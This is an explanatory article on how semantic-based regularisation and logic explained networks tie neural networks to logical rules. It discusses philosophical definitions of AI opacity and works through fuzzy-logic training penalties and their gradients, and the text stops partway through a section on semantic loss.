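# Semantic-based regularisation and logic explained networks: training models that can be described by logical rules

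## What it means for a model to be opaque to someone

Semantic-based regularisation and logic explained networks are two techniques that combine neural networks with symbolic logic. In semantic-based regularisation, a person writes logical rules about a task, such as "every bird with webbed feet is a waterbird", and the training procedure penalises the network for breaking them. A logic explained network is instead trained so that a reader can extract from it, for each class, a short logical formula over properties that people have names for. Both techniques are relevant to explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learning systems understandable, and both may make neural networks somewhat less opaque. A system is opaque, roughly, when it is hard to know how it works or why it gives the outputs it gives. Philosophers have found opacity surprisingly hard to define more precisely,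 and how much a logical rule reduces it depends on the definition.

### A small bird classifier

Suppose a nature reserve wants software that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and land birds. A neural network for this job is a function that takes in the numbers that make up a photograph and puts out a number between 0 and 1, which the wardens read as a score for "waterbird". A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers. The network passes them through layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum (a common one turns every negative sum into zero). The training procedure sets the weights. It starts from random ones, compares the network's outputs on labelled photographs with the right answers, and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error.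 The engineers can print out every weight in the learned function and still have no idea why a given photograph gets a high score.

This classifier has two parts. The concept encoder, g, takes a photograph x and scores it between 0 and 1 on three concepts, which are human-named properties: webbed feet, long legs and a hooked bill. For a photograph of a heron, g might give 0.08, 0.97 and 0.03. The task predictor, f, receives only those three scores and turns them into the class score, say 0.94 for "waterbird". The whole model is f(g(x)), and g makes up nearly all of it.

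The wardens can apply logic to these scores by treating them as answers to yes-or-no questions. A predicate is a symbol such as webbed(x) that is true or false of an object x, and rounding a score at 0.5 gives the predicate a truth value. "A AND B" is true when both parts are true, "A OR B" when at least one is, and "NOT A" when A is false. The implication "A → B", or "if A then B", is false only when A is true and B is false, so a rule about birds with webbed feet is trivially true of a sparrow, which doesn't have them. The symbol ∀x, "for all x", extends a statement about one bird to every bird, as in ∀x (webbed(x) → waterbird(x)).

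Now suppose that the rounded output of f always agrees with this formula, where the double arrow means implication in both directions:

waterbird(x) ↔ webbed(x) OR (longlegs(x) AND NOT hooked(x))

Ducks and gulls satisfy the formula because of their feet, and herons satisfy the part in brackets. The secretary bird, a long-legged African bird of prey, does not qualify because it has a hooked bill. The formula would wrongly include an ostrich, but it would still describe the classifier correctly.

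The right-hand side is in disjunctive normal form, which means it is an OR of ANDs, where a single predicate counts as an AND of one. Any yes-or-no function of finitely many yes-or-no concepts can be written in this form by a mechanical procedure. Three concepts allow eight combinations, and the classifier outputs yes for five of them. We write each of those five as an AND of three items, join them with OR, and simplify the result to the two-part formula above. With twenty concepts, we would have to check 1,048,576 combinations.

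### One answer or the whole model

"This heron counts as a waterbird because it has long legs and no hooked bill" is a local explanation, since it covers one input. The formula is a global explanation, meant to hold for all inputs or for a whole class. But it is global only over concept scores, so it doesn't explain how g gets from pixels to "long legs".

Several of the best-known explanation tools are local, meaning that they capture a system's behaviour only for a limited range of inputs. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) discusses two of them. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) replaces a complicated function with a simple linear one, and LORE (Local Rule-Based Explanations) fits a set of readable decision rules to a limited region of the function. Both are approximations, so they may oversimplify or misrepresent the system's behaviour. A global formula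 applies to all inputs, so it can be wrong about many more of them.

Zednik distinguishes attempts to solve the problem of opacity, by analysing a system after its developers have built it, from attempts to avoid the problem, by changing the learning method so that the system does not become opaque. LIME is an attempt to solve it. The usual example of a model that people can read from its own structure is a small decision tree, a flowchart of if-else questions that an algorithm learns from data. The two logic techniques fit neither description neatly, because both change the training but still produce a neural network full of weights, accompanied by a rule. Zednik does not discuss the avoidance strategy, so applying that account of opacity to logic-trained networks extends it, though I see no obstacle in the account itself.

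### Opaque to whom, and when

Most later authors start from a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). Humphreys had in mind scientific simulations, whose computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce. He calls a process epistemically opaque relative to a person X at a time t when X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* opaque to X when X's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity is therefore always relative to a person and a time. A process may be opaque to a student in September but not in June, and opaque to another person throughout. Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof in which one reader needs a certain step as part of the justification, while another finds the same step trivial enough to drop.

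Whether a model is opaque to someone depends heavily on which elements count as "relevant", and Humphreys lets that vary with the kind of process. Zednik treats an element as something like a step between input and output, and counts it as relevant if the person can cite it to explain another element or the output. Weights, learned representations, hardware states and features of the outside world can all qualify. Zednik considers explanations at all these levels equally legitimate but not equally useful to a given person, and many people need to know about something other than weights.

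To work out who needs what, Zednik borrows a list of six roles from Tomsett and colleagues and applies it to a bank's software for assessing loan risk. The last column gives the kind of question each role mainly raises.

| Role | In the loan example | What the person needs to know | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Bank teller | That a date of birth goes in as YYYYMMDD | What |
| Executor | Back-office employee who decides on the loan | That an output of 0.794 means fairly high risk | Why |
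| Decision-subject | Applicant | Which factors contributed to the decision | Why |
| Data-subject | Earlier customer whose records went into the training data | Which personal data the system holds | Why |
| Examiner | Regulator or lawyer | Whether the system links a foreign birthplace with high risk | Why |
| Creator | Software or hardware engineer | Which internal variables lead from input to output, and where the hardware realises them | How, where |

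The four questions come from the cognitive scientist David Marr's account of levels of explanation. A what-question asks for the function from inputs to outputs. A why-question, in his special sense, asks which regularity in the environment that function tracks. Zednik illustrates the difference with a story, probably apocryphal, about a network that learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. It sorted the pictures correctly, but the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network was tracking the weather. Someone who knew only which label each picture got could have answered the what-question but not the why-question. How-questions concern the intermediate states and steps, and where-questions concern the physical parts that carry them out. Several of these people can therefore make a system transparent by "looking out" at the environment,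 without needing to look inside the system.

The roles are coarse, because two people with the same job may differ in training and background knowledge. Zednik acknowledges this but sets it aside, which is harder to do with logical formulas. A rule that mentions the supercilium, the stripe above a bird's eye, will help a warden who knows the term but not one who doesn't.

### Three things a person may lack

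Facchini and Termine also hold, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, that opacity depends on a person's purposes, background knowledge and cognitive abilities. They classify opacity by what the person is missing.

Access opacity is a lack of knowledge of how the system works. Having access to an element here means being able to locate it and say what it does in the whole. A person may lack this knowledge because the designers keep details secret, because the person doesn't have the training to follow them, or because the system is too complex. The lack can concern the training data, the training procedure or the finished model, and it depends on the level of description. A molecular biologist who wants to use AI to predict cancer will probably be content with a general account of which functions the software computes. A computer scientist who has to check the same software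 may want the algorithms, the program and even the hardware. If the makers provide only the general account, the software is opaque to the computer scientist but open enough for the biologist.

A model is semantically opaque to a person who cannot attach a meaning to what it has stored or to the inferences it runs. A rule-based system stores strings of logical symbols, and a standard semantics maps each symbol to something in the world. A deep network stores numbers, and all we can say about a particular weight is that its value helped to minimise the prediction error. Even when a meaning exists, it may be of no use to the person, because they lack the background to understand it or because it is the wrong sort of meaning for the context.

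Link opacity arises when scientists use a model to study a phenomenon but learn too little from it about the causes, mechanisms or laws that explain, predict or control that phenomenon. Facchini and Termine again use the example of a molecular biologist, who this time wants to understand how mutations in a genome lead to a disease trait. A decision tree and a deep network may both predict the trait, but neither shows the mechanism by which the mutations produce it, so the biologist will probably regard the two as equally opaque.

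They use this case against the "received view", which they find assumed in most technical work on explainable AI. On this view, opacity is an intrinsic property of a system that results from its complexity and from its computing with numbers instead of meaningful symbols, while decision trees, rules and linear models are transparent in themselves. They also report that researchers in the computational neuroscience of vision regard deep networks as *more* transparent than rule-based models, because the networks help explain how a brain-like architecture could carry out high-level visual processes. Facchini and Termine suspect that the received view is popular because the people who hold it are computer scientists, who mostly want to understand a system's internals and check its reliability. Small symbolic models make both jobs easier.

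Facchini and Termine's case of the biologist refutes the claim that rules are transparent without qualification, but not the more modest claim that people find rules easier to follow than networks. The biologist can follow a small tree's path from a set of mutations to a prediction, and can't do this with the deep network, but neither model gives the biologist knowledge of the disease. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) draws the same distinction for simulations, between understanding a simulation and using it to understand a target system. A defender of the received view could therefore accept every fact in the case and reply that "transparent" only ever referred to understanding the model. Facchini and Termine's own taxonomy leaves room for that reply, since they hold that none of their three kinds is necessary or sufficient for another.

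### Are some models harder for everyone?

That modest claim can still be used against the idea that opacity is relative. If no human being can understand a network with a billion weights, the words "to X at t" seem to add nothing. Facchini and Termine grant that as a system grows and its format becomes more complicated, people with limited cognitive resources become less able to explain, predict and control it.

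Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, traces one sort of opacity to size. A network is "inference-opaque" when human experts cannot tell, on inspection, why in general it gives a certain output for a certain input. To find the source, Søgaard proposes taking a small model that everyone finds clear, adding one suspect property, and checking whether the model becomes opaque. One example is a tiny decision tree that outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. In disjunctive normal form it is (red AND cylinder) OR (NOT red AND NOT cylinder). The tree is nonlinear and anyone can follow it, so nonlinearity alone cannot explain why networks are opaque. A tree that tests whether a person is above a certain height and age uses continuous quantities and is just as clear. But most readers could not follow a tree with thousands or millions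 of nested conditions, even though each condition is as symbolic as before.

This also counts against the received view, because a long formula can still be opaque when it is written in logic. Some functions have no short formula in disjunctive normal form. For example, a classifier that outputs yes whenever an odd number of its twenty concepts are present would need 524,288 bracketed terms.

More contentiously, Søgaard denies that meaningless hidden units are a source of opacity in their own right. On this view, a unit that combines several inputs is no more mysterious than "mass" as shorthand for volume times density, and if the combination is hard to grasp, the reason is again its size. The bird classifier suggests otherwise. If we rename its three concepts c1, c2 and c3, the formula becomes "c1 OR (c2 AND NOT c3)". It is as short as before, and a warden could still apply it to the scores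 by hand, but she could no longer tell which birds it picks out. Restoring c1's name would remove an obstacle for her, provided the name is accurate, even though the computation from 150,528 pixel values to c1 would keep all its weights. Semantic opacity is therefore more than a matter of size and should remain a separate category in the taxonomy.

Beisbart objects to this relativity. If a person's own projects settle which elements are relevant, then a process stops being opaque to anyone who does not care about its elements, and opacity becomes "a matter of arbitrary interests". If something else settles it, the definition faces a dilemma, because the large steps in a computation are clearly relevant but few and easy to know about, while single additions are too numerous to know but hardly relevant individually. Beisbart also argues that knowing every step would not be enough to remove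 opacity. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked all the relevant computations in a simulation, but may still fail to see which earlier values were the reason for a later one, or what would have followed if one step had gone differently.

Beisbart instead defines opacity as a matter of degree. A method is opaque to the extent that average scientists who have set it up and applied it for the first time find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This allows methods to be compared without mentioning X or t. However, the definition still refers to observers, namely average scientists, just as the definition of inference-opacity refers to human experts. Both definitions hold the observer fixed, which is sensible for comparing methods but does not make opacity intrinsic to the system. Beisbart even leaves open what opacity would mean if the one who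 understands were a person coupled with a machine.

The six roles also answer the worry about arbitrary interests. An examiner who finds discrimination boring still has to know whether the loan software discriminates, because the job requires it. All that remains of the objection is a fact about people. Someone who wants to trace unaided how inputs lead to outputs will find a short formula easier than a long one, and much easier than a large network. That ranking probably holds for nearly everyone who can read the formula at all. We can infer little from it about whether the symbols mean anything to the reader, and nothing about whether she learns why wading birds have long legs.

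Philosophers disagree about how much of this opacity can be removed. Greif distinguishes those who see it as a technical problem that computational methods can in principle solve from those who think it is essential, either to computation generally or to particular types of AI. Among works from 2025 and 2026, *The Opacity of Descent* takes the essentialist side about training. It argues that researchers cannot foresee what kind of solution stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, will find, and come to understand it only afterwards. This opacity concerns how the weights came about, which Søgaard treats separately as "training-opacity", and a formula that describes the finished network would not remove it. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) accepts that some opacity is irreducible and proposes fitting explanations to people's roles and using institutional oversight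 to deal with the opacity that remains. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) also defines opacity relative to an observer, as the inability of a decision-maker or responsible agent to survey, in good time, the steps from a known input to a desirable output.

*In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (Beisbart, 2026) is the most useful of these newer works for judging logical rules. It compares the 2009 definition with what working scientists complain about when they call machine learning opaque. The definition accounts for part of what they complain about, and another part comes from a shortage of informative higher-level descriptions of the models.

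A formula over named concepts could serve as such a description. For the reserve's classifier, it would add one line alongside a very large number of weights, and an engineer, a warden, a regulator and an ornithologist would each learn something different from it. We can therefore ask which kind of opacity a rule removes, and for whom, whether semantic-based regularisation imposes the rule on a network or a logic explained network produces it.

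## Semantic-based regularisation: logical rules as a training penalty

Semantic-based regularisation starts with rules and uses them to help shape the network during training, whereas the formula for the nature reserve's bird classifier described a network that already existed. Regularisation means adding to the training objective a term that does not measure errors on labelled examples. The usual term keeps the weights small, but here the term measures how badly the network's outputs break the rules.

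To compute the penalty, we need a version of logic that works on scores between 0 and 1, and there are many. They all agree when every score is exactly 0 or 1, but choosing a different one can change how the network trains quite a lot. The list of rules alone therefore doesn't fully describe how the model was trained.

### From kernel machines to deep networks

The method comes from a group at the University of Siena. Diligenti, Gori and colleagues (2010), in *Multitask Kernel-based Learning with Logic Constraints*, combined rules with kernel machines, which are classifiers that compare each new input with stored examples. A function K, the kernel, measures how similar two inputs are. The score of an input x for class k is a weighted sum of similarities to the stored examples xᵢ:

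f_k(x) = Σᵢ w_k,i K(xᵢ, x)

Training sets the weights w. Each predicate, such as "cat" or "animal", has its own function of this kind, and the rules relate the functions' outputs. The objective adds up the errors on labelled examples, a term that keeps the functions smooth, and a penalty for broken rules. The penalty needs no labels, because a photograph with a high score for "cat" and a low one for "animal" breaks the rule "every cat is an animal" whatever it shows. Unlabelled photographs can therefore contribute to training.

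Training an ordinary kernel machine means searching an infinite-dimensional space of functions, but by the representer theorem, the best function always has the form of the weighted sum above, with one term per training example. Diligenti and colleagues proved that this still holds when we add the rules. Like the error term, the penalty depends on a function only through its values at the sample points. Any part of the function that doesn't affect those values can only make the smoothness term worse, so the best function has no such part. The sum now includes terms for the unlabelled examples as well, and training only has to find a finite list of weights.

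Adding the rules also makes the objective non-convex. Without them it is convex (bowl-shaped), so going downhill always leads to the lowest point. But a rule can be satisfied in several ways (the photograph may show an animal, or it may not show a cat), and each is a low point of the penalty. Gradient descent only moves downhill, so it can get stuck in a poor one. The Siena group therefore trained in two stages. They fitted the labelled examples with the rules switched off until training converged, then switched the rules on. Since labels and rules describe the same facts, a model that fits the labels already satisfies the rules on the labelled examples, so the second stage starts near a good solution. The group called the first stage "Piagetian initialization", after Jean Piaget's theory that children learn in stages. On artificial data the rules improved accuracy, mostly where labelled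 examples were sparse.

These rules concerned one object at a time. A companion paper by Diligenti, Gori and colleagues (2023), *Multitask Kernel-based Learning with First-Order Logic Constraints*, covers rules about several objects. For example, if x and y are similar, then f(x) and f(y) must both be true or both be false. That rule amounts to manifold regularisation, an established technique that makes a classifier treat neighbouring inputs alike.

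Diligenti, Gori and Saccà (2017) brought this work together in the journal paper *Semantic-based regularization for learning and inference*. They treat labels as the same kind of constraint as general rules and connect the method with Markov logic networks. These are probabilistic models in which each rule a situation breaks makes it less likely, and rules with larger weights have a larger effect.

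The penalty works with any model that learns by gradient descent, not only kernel machines. Roychowdhury, Diligenti and Gori (2021), in *Regularizing deep networks with prior knowledge*, applied it to deep image classifiers. For a standard set of photographs in ten classes, they wrote 33 rules such as ∀x (cat(x) → mammal(x)), partly from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. The ten classes do not include "mammal" or "flies", so the networks needed additional outputs for such predicates.

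### Deriving the objective

Roychowdhury and colleagues derive the training objective from a stricter problem, in which the network has to obey every rule completely. Let f₁ to f_T be the network's outputs, one for each predicate. E_k is the set of labelled examples for predicate k, y_k(x) is the right answer for x, and L measures the error. The supervised part is

Σ_k β_k Σ_{x in E_k} L(f_k(x), y_k(x)),

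where the number β_k sets how much errors on predicate k count. To this we add the usual penalty on large weights,

(α/2) Σ_k ‖w_k‖²,

where ‖w_k‖² is the sum of the squared weights behind output k and α sets the strength of the penalty.

For each rule h we also need a function Φ_h that takes the network's outputs f(X) on the whole data set X and returns a number between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning that the rule holds completely. The strict problem is to minimise the two terms above subject to

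Φ_h(f(X)) = 1 for every rule h.

This is usually too much to demand. The network may lack the capacity to meet every constraint, and meeting them all may require large weights, which the weight penalty discourages. The standard remedy is to give each constraint a slack variable ξ_h, a non-negative number that records how far the constraint falls short:

1 − Φ_h(f(X)) = ξ_h

The objective then includes the total shortfall, Σ_h ξ_h. To solve the new problem, Roychowdhury and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers. They add a term λ_h (1 − Φ_h(f(X)) − ξ_h) for each rule and look for the point where the derivative with respect to λ_h is zero. That condition simply returns the equation ξ_h = 1 − Φ_h(f(X)). Substituting it removes both the slack variables and the multipliers, and leaves

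minimise Σ_k β_k Σ_{x in E_k} L(f_k(x), y_k(x)) + (α/2) Σ_k ‖w_k‖² + Σ_h (1 − Φ_h(f(X))).

We can also skip the multipliers and replace ξ_h by 1 − Φ_h(f(X)) at once, because the constraint is an equation.

Slack variables change a rule from a condition that any acceptable network must meet into a preference that can be traded off against the others. If raising Φ_h by 0.1 would increase the error on the labels by 0.2, training will leave the rule partly broken. Roychowdhury and colleagues' formula counts all rules equally, whereas *Neural Networks Enhancement with Logical Knowledge* (2020) multiplies each penalty by a weight λ_h, as the 2010 kernel paper did. An engineer can then give "cats are animals" more weight than "birds fly", which has exceptions.

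### Turning a rule into a number

To compute Φ_h, the training program first replaces the variable in a rule such as ∀x (cat(x) → animal(x)) with particular data points. For photograph 17, this produces the grounding cat(17) → animal(17). The network scores each of the two predicates, and we need a way to combine the scores.

Fuzzy logic allows any truth value from 0 to 1. It extends AND to these values with a function T(a, b) called a t-norm. The order and grouping of the inputs must not affect the result, raising an input must never lower the result, and T(a, 1) must equal a. NOT a is 1 − a. In classical logic, "A or B" is equivalent to "not (not-A and not-B)", so a OR b is 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b). The table shows two common t-norms, the product and the Łukasiewicz t-norm.

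| Operation | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | a·b | max(0, a + b − 1) |
| A OR B | a + b − a·b | min(1, a + b) |
| NOT A | 1 − a | 1 − a |
| A → B, clause form | 1 − a + a·b | min(1, 1 − a + b) |
| A → B, residual form | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b/a | min(1, 1 − a + b) |

Implication has two rows because it can be defined in two ways. The clause form computes "NOT A OR B", which is equivalent to "if A then B" in classical logic. The residual form is the largest value z for which T(a, z), the value of a AND z, is no greater than b. The two definitions coincide for Łukasiewicz but not for the product. Under the product, a rule written with an arrow may therefore give a different penalty from the same rule written with NOT and OR.

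Fuzzy versions also lose some of the laws of ordinary logic. *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of methods that combine logic with learning, mentions as a drawback that turning a formula into a fuzzy one alters its semantics. For example, the rule cat(x) → cat(x) is always true in ordinary logic, so it forbids nothing. In the product's clause form, its truth is 1 − a + a², where a is the network's score for cat(x), so a score of 0.5 gives a truth of only 0.75. The penalty, a(1 − a), shrinks as the score approaches 0 or 1, so the rule would still train the network to be more certain about cats. The Łukasiewicz version gives the same rule a truth of exactly 1, so it has no effect on training.

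For longer rules, the program builds a tree. The network's scores enter at the leaves, each branching point applies one operation, and the root gives the truth of the grounding. With the product, the rule "NOT A OR (B AND C)" becomes 1 − a + a·b·c. Backpropagation, which calculates how each weight in a network affects the error, runs from the root down the tree and into the network, so rules need no separate training algorithm.

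"For all" and "there exists" then combine the truth values of the groundings. Roychowdhury and colleagues use the average for "for all" and the maximum for "there exists". Suppose three photographs have cat scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.05 and animal scores of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.1. With the product's clause form, the rule that every cat is an animal has truth 0.64, 0.98 and 0.955 on the three photographs. The average is about 0.86, so the rule's penalty is about 0.14. The statement "some photograph shows a cat" has truth 0.9, the highest cat score. The companion kernel paper instead uses the product's OR for "there exists", which gives 1 − (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.95), or about 0.92.

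Averaging is a lenient way to interpret "for all". If a rule holds perfectly on 999 photographs and fails completely on one, ordinary logic counts the universal statement as false, but the average truth value is 0.999. This leniency suits rules with exceptions, but it also allows a high overall truth value despite a few gross violations.

A rule about pairs of objects can have too many groundings to use them all in training. With 50,000 photographs, such a rule has 2.5 billion, so in practice training has to use a sample of them or only the relevant pairs, such as documents that cite each other.

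### A worked example: cats and animals

Take the first of those photographs, with a score a = 0.9 for "cat" and b = 0.6 for "animal". The product's clause form gives the rule cat(x) → animal(x) a truth of

1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64,

so the penalty is 0.36, which is also a(1 − b). With Łukasiewicz the truth is min(1, 1 − 0.9 + 0.6) = 0.7 and the penalty is 0.3, which is a − b. If we round the scores at 0.5, the photograph shows a cat and an animal and breaks no rule. The penalty is there anyway, because the network is more confident about "cat" than about "animal".

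What matters for training is the gradient, the rate at which the penalty changes as each score changes. For the product's penalty a(1 − b), the rates are

- 1 − b = 0.4 for "cat", so lowering this score reduces the penalty;
- −a = −0.9 for "animal", so raising this score reduces the penalty.

Gradient descent moves each score to reduce the penalty, by an amount proportional to the rate. If we could adjust the scores directly, with a step size of 0.1, "cat" would fall from 0.9 to 0.86 and "animal" would rise from 0.6 to 0.69. The penalty would drop to about 0.27. With the Łukasiewicz penalty, the rates are 1 and −1 as long as a is larger than b, so the same step would take the scores to 0.8 and 0.7 and the penalty to 0.1.

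Training reduces the violation of the rule in two ways, by raising the score for "animal" and by lowering the score for "cat". Only the first change is correct if the photograph shows a cat, and only the second if it shows a furry hat. The penalty is the same in both cases because it does not depend on what the photograph shows. On labelled photographs, the supervised part of the objective can push the scores in the correct direction. On unlabelled ones, the direction depends on the network's starting scores, the choice of operators, and what the network learns from other examples.

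Training adjusts a network's weights rather than its scores directly, which changes these proportions. A network often produces a score by passing an unbounded number through the sigmoid function, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The slope of the sigmoid at a score s is s(1 − s), which is 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.24 at 0.6. The product's rates of change with respect to the numbers before squeezing are therefore 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.036 for "cat" and 0.9 × 0.24 = 0.216 for "animal", in opposite directions. The rule now acts six times as strongly on "animal", the less certain score. In the 2010 kernel machines, the smoothness term instead favours lowering "cat" over raising "animal", because it draws every function towards 0, which stands for "false".

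### How the choice of operator distorts training

Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, worked out these gradients for a large collection of operators, including the ones that semantic-based regularisation uses. They concluded that many of the best-known operators are unsuitable for training.

Their main example is the rule "all ravens are black". Suppose a network labels an object as a raven and as not black. We could trust "raven" and correct the colour, trust the colour and correct "raven", distrust both, or accept the object as an exception. Most things are neither ravens nor black, so the network has most likely mistaken something else for a raven. A good operator should therefore often lower the truth value of the if-part, here "raven", as well as raising that of the then-part, "black".

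Operators differ greatly in this respect. The next table compares four of them on the cat photograph (scores of 0.9 and 0.6) and on a photograph of a chair (0.1 for "cat" and 0.01 for "animal"). Gödel's t-norm defines AND as the minimum of a and b, and its residual implication is 1 if a ≤ b and b otherwise.

| Implication | Cat photo: lowers "cat" at rate | Cat photo: raises "animal" at rate | Chair photo: lowers "cat" at rate | Chair photo: raises "animal" at rate |
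|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, clause form | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Product, residual form | 0.74 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gödel, residual form | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

On the chair photograph, the clause form of the product t-norm mostly lowers "cat", as it should. The residual form of the same t-norm acts ten times as strongly in the wrong direction, training the network to classify the chair as an animal. Gödel's implication never lowers the if-part of the rule.

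The clause form also has faults. When both scores are close to zero, the rule is almost perfectly satisfied, yet the rate for lowering "cat" is still close to 1. Most photographs in a varied collection are like this, so much of the rule's influence goes into lowering scores that are already low. Lowering the first score while raising the second can also produce an odd result. Van Krieken and colleagues describe a network that starts at 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black" and could end at 0.3 and 1. Training has raised "black" because the object looked like a raven, even though the network ends up giving "raven" a low score.

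The same difficulty arises when the then-part contains alternatives. In another of their examples, the rule is that every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. For an object that is probably part of a chair, the network outputs 0.5 for "cushion" and 0.1 for "armrest". With the product operators, the gradient is 0.77 for "cushion" and 0.43 for "armrest", so the rule reinforces the network's existing guess, which may be wrong.

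How we translate "for all" matters even more. If we take the minimum over all groundings, only the worst one receives any gradient, and that one may well be a real exception to the rule, such as a raven painted red. If we chain the Łukasiewicz AND over n groundings, the result is zero unless nearly all of them are nearly true. Van Krieken and colleagues proved that the gradient is then non-zero for only one in n! combinations of truth values, which is one in 3,628,800 for ten groundings. Summing the logarithms of the truth values instead gives every grounding a gradient, which is larger the more that grounding violates the rule.

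To test these predictions, they trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, with only 1% of the images labelled. The rules connected the digits with a learned predicate "same", which is true when two images show the same digit. For example, if x is a zero and y is the same digit as x, then y is a zero. Without rules, the network reached 95.2% accuracy. With product operators throughout, the clause form raised this to 96.5%, while the residual form lowered it to 94.8%.

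Van Krieken and colleagues also used the true labels to measure how much of the gradient pointed in the right direction. With the residual form, 62% of the gradient went to the then-parts of the rules, and only 4% of that portion was correct. With the clause form, 8% went to the then-parts, and 72% of that portion was correct, while 99% of the gradient on the if-parts was correct.

They then varied one operator at a time. Łukasiewicz implication reached 96.0% and Gödel's 90.5%. Their gradients differ only in that Gödel's does not change the if-part, so this comparison is the clearest evidence that a rule has to be able to lower "cat" as well as raise "animal". Among the versions of "for all", the sum of logarithms reached 96.3%, the minimum 86.6% and Łukasiewicz 78.2%, which shows that with a badly chosen operator, training with a true rule can give lower accuracy than training without it.

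This is one small benchmark, and the baseline alone varied by about 0.2 points, so the gaps between the better operators don't mean much. The large drops are more informative, and the analysis had predicted them. The best result, 98.0%, came from combining more rules with a mixture of operators from different t-norms. Such mixtures satisfy even fewer laws of logic, so two logically equivalent rules may train the network differently. The best result was still below the 98.9% that ladder networks, which learn from partly labelled data without rules, had reached with 100 labelled images.

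The criticism applies to some versions of semantic-based regularisation more than others. According to van Krieken and colleagues, the method uses residual implications with an average for "for all". They consider the average reasonable because every grounding receives some gradient, but they advise against the residual implication of the product. Roychowdhury and colleagues instead used a variant of Łukasiewicz logic with the minimum for AND, which makes the penalty convex for many rules. They switched on the convex rules first and the others later. The penalty is convex only in the scores, though, because a deep network's scores are not a convex function of its weights.

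### Taking the loss from the t-norm

The Siena group had meanwhile looked for a principle to replace trial and error. In *On the relation between Loss Functions and T-Norms*, Giannini, Marra and colleagues (2019) point out that the usual method involves separate choices of a t-norm, a way to express "for all", and the penalty 1 − Φ. An average has no justification within fuzzy logic as a version of "for all", because it behaves like neither AND nor OR. They propose to derive all three from a single function.

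Many t-norms have a generator, a decreasing function g with g(1) = 0, such that

T(a, b) = g⁻¹(g(a) + g(b)),

with an upper limit on the sum where g(0) is finite. The generator turns AND into addition. For g(x) = 1 − x we get the Łukasiewicz t-norm, and for g(x) = −ln x we get the product, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying. Since g is zero for a completely true statement and grows as the truth falls, it can also serve as the loss. "For all" is then a long AND, so its loss is the sum of g over the groundings.

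With the product t-norm, this gives −Σ ln(truth), which becomes cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, when the rules just state the labels. This is an attraction of the theory, because one formula then covers both labels and rules. The theory also shows that the penalty 1 − Φ corresponds to the Łukasiewicz t-norm, so using it with the product t-norm mixes two systems.

For the cat photograph, the product's clause form now gives a loss of −ln 0.64, or about 0.45, instead of 0.36. The rate for lowering "cat" becomes 0.4/0.64 = 0.625, and the rate for raising "animal" becomes 0.9/0.64, or about 1.41. Both rates have grown by the same factor, so the imbalance between the if-part and the then-part is unchanged. The new loss does make badly broken rules count for more, which agrees with van Krieken and colleagues' result that a sum of logarithms is the best version of "for all".

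On that point the theory may even lead to a worse choice. In *T-Norms Driven Loss Functions for Machine Learning*, Marra, Giannini and colleagues (2019) extended the approach from labels to general rules. They showed that the inverse function g⁻¹ cancels out for most operations, making the computation simpler and more stable. It cancels for the residual implication but not for the product's OR, on which the clause form depends. For the residual form the loss is max(0, g(b) − g(a)). On the chair photograph, the product version of this loss raises "animal" at a rate of 100 and lowers "cat" at a rate of 10, the same ten-to-one imbalance as before but on a larger scale.

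The experiments give the approach some support. Giannini and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with labels only. Cross-entropy converged faster than the Łukasiewicz loss, and some other generators were faster still. Marra and colleagues included an actual rule. They classified 3,312 scientific papers into six fields, using the rule that a paper and the papers it cites belong to the same field. The rule helped with every generator they tried, but the best generator depended on how many papers had labels:

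| Papers with labels | Labels only, product | With the rule, product | With the rule, Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 71.6% | 79.4% | 78.6% |
| 10% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 70.7% |

Marra and colleagues attribute the reversal to exceptions to the rule. Papers sometimes cite work from other fields, and the logarithm penalises these exceptions heavily. When labels are scarce, the rule dominates training, and the milder Łukasiewicz loss does better. This explanation is plausible, and it limits what the theory can achieve. The generator determines the loss, but choosing a generator still depends on whether the rule has exceptions in the subject matter. The comparison also changes the t-norm and the loss together, so it doesn't show whether matching the two is better than combining the product t-norm with the simpler penalty 1 − Φ.

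### Semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks

Two related methods differ from semantic-based regularisation in its most disputable choices. Xu and colleagues' semantic loss uses probability instead of fuzzy logic. It treats each score as the probability that a predicate is true, independently of the others, and adds up the probabilities of all combinations of truth values that satisfy the rule. For the cat photograph, "cat and animal" has probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, "animal but not cat" has 0.06, and "neither" has 0.04. The loss is the negative logarithm of their sum, −ln 0.64, or about 0.45.

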